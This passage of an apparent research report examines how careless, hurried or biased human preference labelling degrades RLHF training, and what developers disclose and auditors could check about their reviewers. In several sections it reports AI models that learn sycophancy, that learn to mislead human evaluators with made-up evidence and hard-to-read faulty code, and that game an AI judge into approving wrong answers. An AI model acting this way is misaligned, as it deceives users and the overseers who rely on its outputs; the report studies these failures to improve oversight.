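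A developer can make up for a smaller lead by buying more labels. The margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. When careful reviewers are nearly evenly split, a lead 0.7 times as large therefore takes 1 / 0.7², or about twice, as many labels to measure equally well, and a lead 0.4 times as large takes about six times as many. When 80% of careful reviewers agree, these multiples rise to 2.6 and 9.2, because votes that split 71–29 or 62–38 vary more by chance than votes that split 80–20. In that case, a project that needed 10,000 careful labels would need about 26,000 with the random clickers and 92,000 with the hostile reviewers.

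Collecting more labels makes the estimate more precise, but random clicking still makes the preference look weaker than it is. If 30% of labels are random clicks, an 80% preference among careful reviewers is recorded as 71%. In the Bradley–Terry formula, that reduces the gap between the two answers' scores from 1.39 points to 0.90. The reduction is larger for stronger preferences. If 99% of careful reviewers reject a dangerous answer, the same share of random clicks lowers the figure to 84% and the gap from 4.6 points to 1.7. A developer that knows this share can recover the original preference, since (0.71 − 0.15) / 0.7 = 0.8. Gold tasks are one way to estimate it.

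### Experiments with flipped labels

Researchers usually simulate bad labels by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in some training pairs. If 30% of reviewers click at random, the effect is the same as flipping 15% of careful labels, because half the random clicks match what a careful reviewer would have chosen.

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a small language model to write summaries and hold helpful conversations. A larger reward model supplied the correct preference labels, and the researchers then made some of them wrong. The same reward model judged whether training had improved the answers. The trained model's win rate against its starting version fell by less than ten points for each extra ten percentage points of errors when the error rate was below 30%, and by 20 to 30 points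 when it was above 40%. Training still helped when 45% of the labels were wrong, but did slight harm when half were.

Those results suggest that a team with 30% random clickers would lose little. The error rate would reach 30% only if 60% of the team clicked at random.

Wang, Liu and colleagues ran a similar test on newer models in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026). They trained reward models on public preference data with some labels flipped, then had each reward model pick the best of 20 answers. GPT-5 compared the chosen answer with the language model's default answer. The table shows how often the chosen answer won.

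| Model and task | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped | 40% flipped, corrected training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, dialogue | 80.0% | 78.3% | 69.7% | 72.6% |
| Llama, summaries | 79.4% | 76.4% | 69.1% | 77.5% |
| Qwen, dialogue | 63.4% | 55.5% | 43.9% | 58.2% |
| Qwen, summaries | 81.3% | 76.2% | 63.3% | 71.6% |

Flipping 20% of the labels lowered scores by 2 to 8 points, and flipping 40% lowered them by 10 to 20. The last column shows results with Wang and colleagues' training formula, which works backwards from the flipped labels to the original preferences. The formula recovered some of the lost points in every case, but it assumes that one answer in each pair is always truly better. It would therefore treat the 20% of careful reviewers who prefer B as mistaken, even if they have good reasons.

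A developer's usual measurements may not reveal the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) flipped labels in a public set of comparisons from Anthropic and trained two reward models of different sizes. Flipping 10% of the labels lowered the smaller model's accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it favours the labelled answer, by only 0.9 points. The average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of labels were flipped, and the larger model's gap halved at about 33%. This is roughly what the algebra predicts, because flips shrink the gap long before they reverse which answer scores higher. Accuracy does eventually fall, and in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), which trained the language model directly on the preferences, it dropped from 63.6% to 55.2% when 40% of labels were flipped.

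Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. When half the labels were flipped, the chosen answers scored no better than random picks on a reward model trained on the original labels. Yet the scores from the model trained on flipped labels kept rising as the number of answers grew, so a developer watching only those scores would have seen steady improvement.

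Flipped labels imitate random clicking by contractors fairly well, though the "clean" labels contain mistakes too. Gao and colleagues estimate that 20% to 40% of preferences in commonly used data, including data labelled by AI, are wrong. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people agreed with the original labels in Anthropic's set only 56% of the time, although some of that disagreement may be legitimate.

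Random flips imitate fatigue or haste less well, because tired or hurried reviewers probably make more mistakes when the two answers are close in quality. Wu found that flipping the closest 30% of pairs did far more damage than flipping the clearest 30%. But that test flipped all the close pairs, and even a tired reviewer would get about half of them right. One type of noise that Gao and colleagues tested made errors more likely on close pairs, but it did no more harm than purely random flips at the same rate.

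Asking reviewers to explain their choices may not reveal carelessness. Wu showed participants the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it and asked them to justify it. Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps. Many wrote reasons that fitted the substituted answer, so a sensible explanation is weak evidence that a reviewer compared the answers carefully.

All these experiments used models that are small by the standards of current chatbots. A more important limitation is that the flips were unrelated to the answers' style, which is unlikely to be true of the mistakes hurried reviewers make.

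### Mistakes that reviewers share

Hurried reviewers may all rely on the same cues, such as length or a confident tone. Suppose 30% of a team always pick the longer of two answers, while the rest review carefully and 60% of them prefer the shorter one. The shorter answer gets 42% of the votes (0.7 × 60%) and loses.

More labels would make the developer more confident of the wrong conclusion. With 100 votes, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so the developer might still suspect that the answers are equally good. With 10,000 votes, it is about one point. Majority voting doesn't help, since a majority of three reviewers from this team would choose the shorter answer only 38% of the time. A preference would show up in the labels despite a bias this strong only if more than 71% of careful reviewers held it.

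*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that stress could have a similar effect. Reviewers working under the same distressing conditions might all start to favour, for example, more emotional replies. Agreement checks would miss the change because the reviewers would agree with each other. The paper proposes ways to test this but reports no experiment, and it notes that most evidence of strain comes from content moderators.

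The evidence for a shared preference for agreement is better. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) study how training makes models more sycophantic, meaning more likely to endorse a user's false belief. They cite earlier research finding that people prefer answers that match the user's views, even after allowing for truthfulness.

Training can turn a slight leaning in the votes into a much larger change in the model. In the simplest version of their analysis, all agreeing answers get one score and all corrections get another, so that

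odds of agreeing after training = odds before × e^(β × g)

where g is the gap between the two scores and β is how strongly training favours high scores. If reviewers choose the agreeing answer 62% of the time, g is 0.49. A model that endorsed false beliefs in 20% of its answers would do so in 29% with β at 1, and in 64% with β at 4. A model that almost never agreed to begin with would change less, from 1% to about 7% at the stronger setting.

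Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. Choosing the highest-scoring of many replies made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. Shared bias is therefore a real problem in existing reward models, although the corrections scored higher on most of these questions.

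The experiment doesn't show that haste causes the bias. A careful reviewer may also favour agreement out of politeness, or because they share the user's mistake. Paying for slower review would help where reviewers would have rejected an answer if they had checked it, but not where they share the user's mistaken belief.

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026), a position paper, argues that no amount of preference data can remove the bias, because asking which answer is better cannot separate being right from being agreeable. That is a good reason not to rely on more of the same comparisons, but it doesn't rule out other remedies. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the score whenever a reply endorses a false belief. They prove that the right penalty would stop training from increasing sycophancy, but the method needs a reliable way to detect agreement, and they did not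 test it on a trained model.

### Training on what people approve

Shared weaknesses matter more once a model starts to exploit them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, provided the first systematic evidence of this with human evaluators. They trained models with about seven billion parameters to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on votes by users of a public chatbot comparison site and the other on people's ratings of answers to the same kind of question. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two simplest tests, because people checking code in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests.

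The researchers then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge answers from before and after training. The readers had three minutes for each answer and the students had ten. Approval rose in all three versions of the experiment, but the models' accuracy barely improved.

| What the model trained on | Rise in approval | Wrong answers caught before training | Wrong answers caught after |
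|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, chatbot users' votes | 9.4 points | 53% | 30% |
| Questions, ratings for the same task | 6.0 points | 59% | 35% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 70% | 52% |

After training, the models defended wrong answers with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and could pass every test the student evaluators wrote. The evaluators had kept up their effort, since they earned more for correct judgements and spent at least as long on these answers as on those from before training.

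Training therefore lowered c, the share of faults that an eligible reviewer catches, even though the reviewers had not changed. If c fell by the same proportion as in the second row, the reviewers in the earlier hypothetical example would catch about 342 faults instead of 578, for the same hours and bill.

The experiment is weaker evidence about time pressure. The time limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, and their ratings were not used in training. One of the reward models learned from evaluators who had no time limit. Wen and colleagues did not compare short limits with long ones. When they instead trained models on whether answers were actually correct, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed training signal was the cause, whether the flaw came from haste or from the difficulty of the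 task.

Experiments from 2026 found similar behaviour when AI judges replaced people. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model learned to make wrong answers more persuasive to a judge that had no reference answer. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained to score well with a small AI judge began to write very long replies that repeatedly reaffirmed what the other person had said. These tactics worked less well on a stronger judge that the researchers had not used in training, which suggests that a better reviewer would limit the problem.

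### AI feedback as a replacement for contracted labels

AI feedback and automatic tests may be replacing human labels for simple preference comparisons, but developers' spending on human work has not fallen, so weak review can still matter.

Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than a year earlier, and about 91% of it came from companies that build general-purpose AI models. 茄子 (2026) relays these figures in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* from a report by The Information on a financial document. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million over the six months. At an average of $50 an hour, that would buy about eight million hours of work. The six largest Chinese developers also spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms, according to a Forbes estimate cited in EconoTimes' *Reports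 Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*.

Revenue can grow without people reviewing more answers, because the work has become more expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that civil rights attorneys are paid $400 an hour. At that rate, $1 million buys 2,500 hours of work, compared with 62,500 hours from a labeller paid $16 an hour.

According to *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, developers have also moved from buying labels to buying tasks, simulated environments in which a model can practise, and programs called verifiers that check whether it succeeded. Vendors now supply scoring rules and networks of experts along with the data. In July 2026, Mercor bought Deeptune, a start-up that designs these simulated environments.

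These products still depend on human judgement, but each judgement now affects more of the training. A reviewer who misjudges one preference comparison spoils one label, while an expert who writes a wrong criterion into a rubric can spoil the score of every answer that an AI grader marks with it, perhaps thousands. Other people's labels cannot cancel out this mistake the way they could cancel out random clicks.

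Automatic tests can contain such mistakes too. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems for measuring models, after finding serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems it examined. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of research, notes that rule-based checkers in mathematics can reject a correct answer because its format is unfamiliar. It also lists biases in AI judges, including a preference for long answers. In Wu's tests, the median AI judge abandoned its choice 91% of the time under explicit pressure. Replacing hurried people with these judges could leave the same bias in place.

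Developers need people to check the AI graders. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a grader to reproduce the criticisms human reviewers had made. When they rewarded it for covering as many of the human criticisms as possible, it wrote far too many of its own. When they used a stricter measure, it repeated itself instead. The human reviews were still a useful standard, but the researchers had to keep adjusting how they compared the grader's criticisms with them.

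Developers can also judge a vendor by the effect of its data. 虎嗅网 describes buyers who train a model with and without a batch, compare the results, and blacklist suppliers whose data is poor. This test could expose a vendor whose workers click at random, even if its timesheets and agreement scores looked fine. It is less useful when the vendor's workers and the evaluators who compare the two models share a bias. If both groups like long, confident answers, the biased batch will appear to have improved the model.

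When answers are clearly right or wrong, a small amount of trustworthy checking can keep a model from learning to get wrong answers approved. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model trained on an AI evaluator's verdicts at first became better at reasoning. Later its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to get a "yes" for wrong solutions. Including known answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. In a set of 100,000 prompts, that would be 1,000 answers, few enough for experts to check each one twice. No such answer key exists for a cover letter or a reply to somebody in distress, so for these the developer still depends on reviewers who take the time to read.

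## What developers disclose and what an outsider could check

Most of the figures needed to calculate effective capacity, from contracted hours to the share of faults caught, are in the private records of developers and vendors. Outsiders learned about Project Lily from leaked documents, and about the 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms because the company had to explain a security failure. Developers' routine publications contain much less about contracted reviewers, and the older ones are often more informative.

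### What developers publish about their reviewers

Chalkidis surveyed what five companies had published over three years about six model families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen. He looked for answers to the same ten questions in their papers, technical reports and system cards (documents describing a model's training and tests). The questions include how each company recruited and prepared annotators, how much preference data it collected and whether it published the data. Reading these documents shows what the companies chose to describe, but not whether the descriptions are true.

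OpenAI's fullest account of its annotators is its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company used 40 contractors. It screened them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers about sensitive content and how to rank answers. It also published its guidelines and the contractors' demographics. Chalkidis found no further information about how OpenAI hired or prepared annotators for GPT-4 or later models.

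Anthropic was similarly open in 2022, when it said that it had chosen its most prolific Mechanical Turk workers and had not filtered them by agreement or any other direct measure of label quality. For Claude 3 and Claude 4, it says only that it works with several data work platforms.

| Documentation | Suppliers | Screening of workers | Where workers live | Volume of preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
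| OpenAI, InstructGPT (2022) | Upwork, Scale AI | Agreement with researchers | 53% South-East Asia, 17% United States | About 51,000 prompts |
| OpenAI, GPT-4 and later | Not given | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Mechanical Turk, Upwork | Most prolific workers chosen | United States | About 160,000 comparisons |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 4 | Several unnamed platforms | Not given | Not given | Not given |
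| Google, Gemini | Not given | General statement about best practice | Not given | Not given |

Where the table has a blank, an outsider can't tell whether a newer model had better reviewers than an older one. The company may still be screening reviewers and counting their work.

Even the detailed accounts don't reveal how much review people did, because a training set can contain many more or far fewer comparisons than the number of reviews behind it. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to a prompt, and the company then split each ranking into pairs. Four answers make 6 pairs and nine make 36, so if contractors ranked answers to each of the 51,000 prompts once, they could have produced anything from about 306,000 to 1.8 million comparisons. OpenAI then dropped ties, and Anthropic dropped comparisons in which the worker expressed only the weakest preference.

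An outsider also needs to see the contractors' instructions to judge whether a rating was right. OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness first when labelling training data but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the same choice between two answers could be right in one task and wrong in the other.

Outsiders can check the labels when a developer releases the data itself. Anthropic published its 160,000 comparisons from 2022, and Wu used public data of this kind to test whether new people agreed with Anthropic's labels. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat that test for the GPT series, because the company has released none of the preference data for those models.

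### Stanford's Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced at Stanford University, scores developers one or zero on each of a long list of disclosures. In the December 2025 edition, Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a point for describing how it acquires training data, which includes buying it from data-labelling services and paid contractors. Anthropic scores zero on all three indicators about human-generated data, which cover the main sources of that data, the instructions given to them, and workers' pay, location and protections.

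Anthropic told Stanford CRFM, which compiles the index, that it uses internal teams and "a variety of third party data generation vendors", and that further details are proprietary. Anthropic had published instructions for annotators in earlier research, but Stanford CRFM gave no credit for them because it was unclear whether Anthropic still used them.

Anthropic scored zero for labour practices despite a partial disclosure. The index gives the point only to developers that disclose workers' pay, name any country with at least a quarter of them, and describe their protections. Anthropic has published wellbeing standards for crowd work, but not the pay figures the index requires. Its contract terms require vendors to meet the minimum expectations in those standards and only to "consider implementing" the best practices. Because Anthropic doesn't name the vendors, outsiders would struggle to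 check whether they do either.

The index measures openness, not the quality of what a company discloses, so a high score would not settle the matter. A developer that said it did not know its workers' conditions would earn the point for labour practices. A developer could also earn all three points without stating how many hours people worked, how often they agreed or what share of faults they caught.

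Developers' statements about human review can sound more informative than they are. In its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (February 2026), Anthropic says that human trainers review Claude's responses during training and reinforce better ones "over thousands of iterations". It doesn't give the number of trainers or responses, so readers can't tell how much review was done. Anthropic and OpenAI are more precise about how many agent transcripts people read, but those readers appear to be employees, not contractors.

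### How research papers describe their annotators

Academic researchers report more than developers do, but they often leave out what a reader needs to judge the quality of the work. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) surveys papers on natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. The researchers searched titles and abstracts from six leading venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "human evaluation". Of the 1,995 candidate papers, 1,603 contained usable descriptions of human annotation. The researchers counted tasks separately, because a paper can describe several with different workers, and found 2,667.

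A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read each paper and filled in a form with 26 categories. To test the model, people completed the same form for 72 tasks in 41 other papers and settled their disagreements. Agreement between the model's answers and the settled ones had an alpha of 0.606, slightly above the 0.585 between individual people. Both figures are below the conventional minimum of 0.667, partly because many papers describe their annotation so vaguely that careful readers disagree about what the authors did.

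| Detail | Share of tasks for which papers reported it |
|---|---|
| How researchers recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Number of items annotated | 86.0% |
| Annotation guidelines released | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

These rates may be too high for the field as a whole, since papers that mention annotation in the title or abstract probably describe it more carefully. Researchers may also have taken steps they didn't report, such as training their annotators.

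Kunilovskaya and colleagues also scored each task by dividing the number of details reported by the number that applied. For example, a task done by only one person did not lose points for leaving out agreement between annotators. Scores rose from 2018 to 2021 and then more slowly. In 2022 the field introduced a checklist that asks authors about data, annotation and ethics, but the researchers found no evidence of a substantial immediate improvement. The checklist may have formalised habits that were already spreading.

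Papers that used people to evaluate a model's output left out details of recruitment, pay, training and quality control more often than papers that used people to build a dataset, and this gap lasted throughout the period. The omissions are a particular problem for claims that one model is better than another, because the evidence may come from a few dozen people about whom the reader knows almost nothing.

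Outsiders could also use the method to help monitor developers. Building the human-checked set cost about €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 for each of its 41 papers. Using the model to extract data from the large collection cost €8,300, or about €5 for each paper kept. At that price, a small organisation could compare every new system card with the last one and list what had disappeared, though people would still have to check the results.

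### What an appeals figure can reveal

Anthropic regularly publishes one set of figures that bears on the quality of its decisions, covering how many accounts it bans, how many users appeal and how many appeals succeed. It released the figures for the second half of 2025 in January 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and those for the first half of 2026 in July (Anthropic, 2026). The percentages below are calculated from its rounded numbers.

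| | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Successful appeals | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Successful appeals as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Successful appeals as a share of bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

The 3.3% figure can't be read as the share of bans that were wrong in 2025, because only about one banned account in 28 led to an appeal, and the people who appealed were not a random sample. Someone with an innocent explanation has more reason to appeal than someone running many fake accounts. Others may not know they can appeal, or may open another account instead.

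The decision on an appeal can also be wrong. Whoever decides it may tend to confirm the original verdict if they see it first. Some appeals may have been decided in a different half-year from the ban. The figures also exclude users who broke the rules and kept their accounts, so they cannot be used to measure missed violations.

The link between the published figures and the real error rate is

share of bans that were wrong = share reversed / (p × q)

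where p is the share of wrongly banned users who appeal and q is the share of those appeals that succeed. This assumes that only wrongly banned users win. If half of them appealed and 90% of those won, about 0.26% of the bans in 2025 were wrong. If only a fifth appealed and half of those won, the figure would be about 1.2%. For the first half of 2026, the same assumptions give 0.8% and 3.7%.

The rise from 3.3% to 10.6% is therefore hard to interpret. Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake, decided appeals more carefully or become more lenient. The mix of people appealing may also have changed.

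The number of appeals indicates how much work is involved. If a person spent five minutes on each, 52,000 appeals in six months would keep about four people busy full time, and 398,000 would need about 32. A team that stayed at four would have had about 39 seconds for each appeal. Outsiders cannot tell from Anthropic's published totals whether it hired more people, cut the time per appeal or handed decisions to software. On the same page, Anthropic breaks down its reports of child sexual abuse material by how it detected them, with 84% coming from a tool that matches known images. It could easily add a similar breakdown of appeals by whether a person or a program decided them.

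To find the real error rate, Anthropic could have people re-examine a random sample of bans, including those nobody appealed, without showing them the first decision.

### What the law requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online services, comes closest to a legal duty to report human review capacity. In the adopted text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), Article 42(2) requires very large online platforms to report the people they assign to content moderation in the EU, broken down by official language. They must also describe these people's qualifications, language skills, training and support.

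This duty appears not to cover ChatGPT. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA, its first designation of an AI chatbot. But Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the Commission classed it as a search engine. Article 42(2) mentions only platforms, while the paragraphs before and after it name both platforms and search engines. The omission of search engines looks deliberate, although the Commission or a court could interpret the article differently.

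The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) gives both kinds of service the same reporting templates, which include a section on moderation staff. The templates are meant to help services comply with the DSA's duties, so a search engine is not obliged to fill in that section just because the templates include it. The templates do make reports easier to compare, since services must publish the reports in a machine-readable format and keep them public for at least five years.

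Even if the staffing duty applied to ChatGPT, it would probably not cover the hundreds of contractors who mark replies for flattery or stock phrasing, because it covers people who deal with illegal content and breaches of the service's terms. A staff count also measures only nominal capacity. Article 42(2) requires accuracy figures only for automated moderation, so a platform can comply without reporting how many faults its human moderators catch.

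ChatGPT faces other duties, which apply by January 2027 according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). OpenAI will have to assess the service's systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, take measures against them, and pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditors may inspect relevant data and premises and question the company. Their fee may not depend on the result, and they must not have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

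These audits test compliance with the DSA, and an auditor has no general duty to estimate how well contractors review a model's answers. But the law lists extra moderation resources among the measures a company can take against a risk. If OpenAI relied on human reviewers as such a measure, an auditor could reasonably ask how many there were and whether they were effective. OpenAI would also have to publish the audit report, with confidential passages removed.

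Article 14 of the EU AI Act, on human oversight, will require providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as some used in hiring, so that people can supervise them in use and override or stop them. The overseer under this rule is someone who uses the finished system, such as a recruiter, not the contractor who compared its answers during training.

Neither Article 42(2) of the DSA nor Article 14 of the AI Act requires a developer to disclose how many hours of human review it bought for a model, who did the work or how many faults the reviewers caught.

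### What an auditor would need

An auditor estimating effective capacity would need evidence for each factor in the formula, because a good result on one can hide a bad result on another.

| Factor | Main evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Contracted hours | Contracts, amendments and invoices | Changes agreed informally |
| Share of hours staffed | Payments to individual workers | Unpaid work, shared accounts |
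| Share of time on tasks | Task and queue logs | Reading with the tracker switched off |
| Items reviewed per hour | Records of finished tasks | Tasks finished without reading |
| Eligible people using their own judgement | Identity checks, qualifying tests and interviews | Rule-breaking that nobody admits |
| Share of faults caught | Hidden gold tasks and blind re-review | Faults that every reviewer overlooks |

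The auditor should begin by comparing these records. If a vendor has billed for 9,000 hours but paid its workers for 7,000, the auditor can ask who, if anyone, worked the other 2,000. Matching a complete list of finished tasks to the invoices also prevents the vendor from leaving its worst work out of the sample. The auditor should draw the sample only after the work is finished, so that nobody knows in advance which items to treat with extra care.

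Hidden gold tasks are the best way to measure how many faults reviewers catch, because faults may be rare in real work. If 1% of items are faulty, a random sample of 1,000 contains only about ten faults. If reviewers caught seven of them, their true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Planting 200 faulty items would narrow the margin of error to about six or seven percentage points.

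However, gold tasks cannot separate the last two factors. In the earlier invented example, eligible people using their own judgement do 90% of the reviews and catch 70% of faults. Reviews from chatbots or borrowed accounts make up the rest and catch 40%. The gold tasks would show only the combined catch rate of 67%. To learn each group's share of the work, the auditor would have to connect results to individual workers and find out how they did the job.

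Blind re-review of a random sample is still worth doing because it shows how often reviewers reject sound items and whether the planted faults resemble those in real work. The second reviewers should come from outside the original vendors so they are less likely to make the same mistakes.

An auditor can learn from interviews what the logs leave out, such as the time Chris spent reading his instructions at Mercor with the tracker switched off. The auditor, not the vendor, should pick people at random from the payment records, including some who have left. Workers would need a written release from their non-disclosure agreements and payment for their time.

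Interviews are less reliable for counting misconduct. If 10% of workers let someone else use their account, a random group of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one who does. If only a third of these workers would admit it, the chance that anyone in the group reports it falls to about 64%. Veselovsky and colleagues found that workers were similarly reluctant to admit using ChatGPT.

The auditor also needs records from the developer, because the vendor may not know what happened to the reviews. A developer might throw away half the ratings or never act on the faults that reviewers found. To check any claim about coverage, the auditor would need to know how much output there was in total and how much of it people read.

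### Objections to disclosure

Developers mainly object that these details are trade secrets. Anthropic gave this reason when it declined to tell the Transparency Index more about its vendors. The objection is strongest for instructions and rubrics, which may show competitors what a developer is trying to improve next. Vendors' names could also help a rival recruit the same specialists or an attacker decide whom to target.

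Keeping information from competitors is a weaker reason to withhold totals. A competitor would learn little about how to build a model from the number of hours reviewed or the share of planted faults caught. OpenAI and Anthropic published more than this in 2022, although they had fewer competitors then. Vendors work for several developers at once, and contractors move between those developers' projects, so some of the information probably reaches competitors anyway.

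The EU's Digital Services Act offers a workable compromise. A company may remove confidential passages from the public versions of its risk and audit reports, but it must give regulators the complete text and its reasons. The European Commission expects a reason for each removal and does not accept that a whole risk assessment is confidential. A developer could similarly publish its total hours and catch rates while showing its contracts and rubrics only to an auditor.

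User privacy is a more serious objection on a project like Lily. Each time an auditor re-reviews a conversation, another stranger reads a user's private messages. Masking software reduces this harm but doesn't remove it, which is a good reason to measure catch rates with invented conversations and keep the random sample of real ones small. Auditors could also read the real conversations on the developer's own systems, so that no copies leave the company.

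One objection is that an audit may give vendors an excuse to watch workers more closely. Vendors already collect screenshots and face scans, and noyb's complaints about Outlier show that the legality of such monitoring is in dispute. An auditor can check most of the factors without this material, using task times, payments and gold results linked by a code instead of the worker's name.

Identity is the exception, since nobody can detect a borrowed account without checking who is using it. Rechecking a random sample of workers would give an estimate of how many accounts are borrowed, without scanning everybody's face every day. Kunilovskaya and colleagues similarly warn that demands for more detail about annotators in research papers should not push authors to collect sensitive data they don't need.

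Workers also need assurance that the vendor will not use the audit against them. If a worker were dismissed for admitting to using a chatbot, others would have good reason to deny it, and the estimate would become less accurate. The auditor should report results only for groups large enough that individuals can't be identified, and should withhold the interview notes from both the vendor and the developer.
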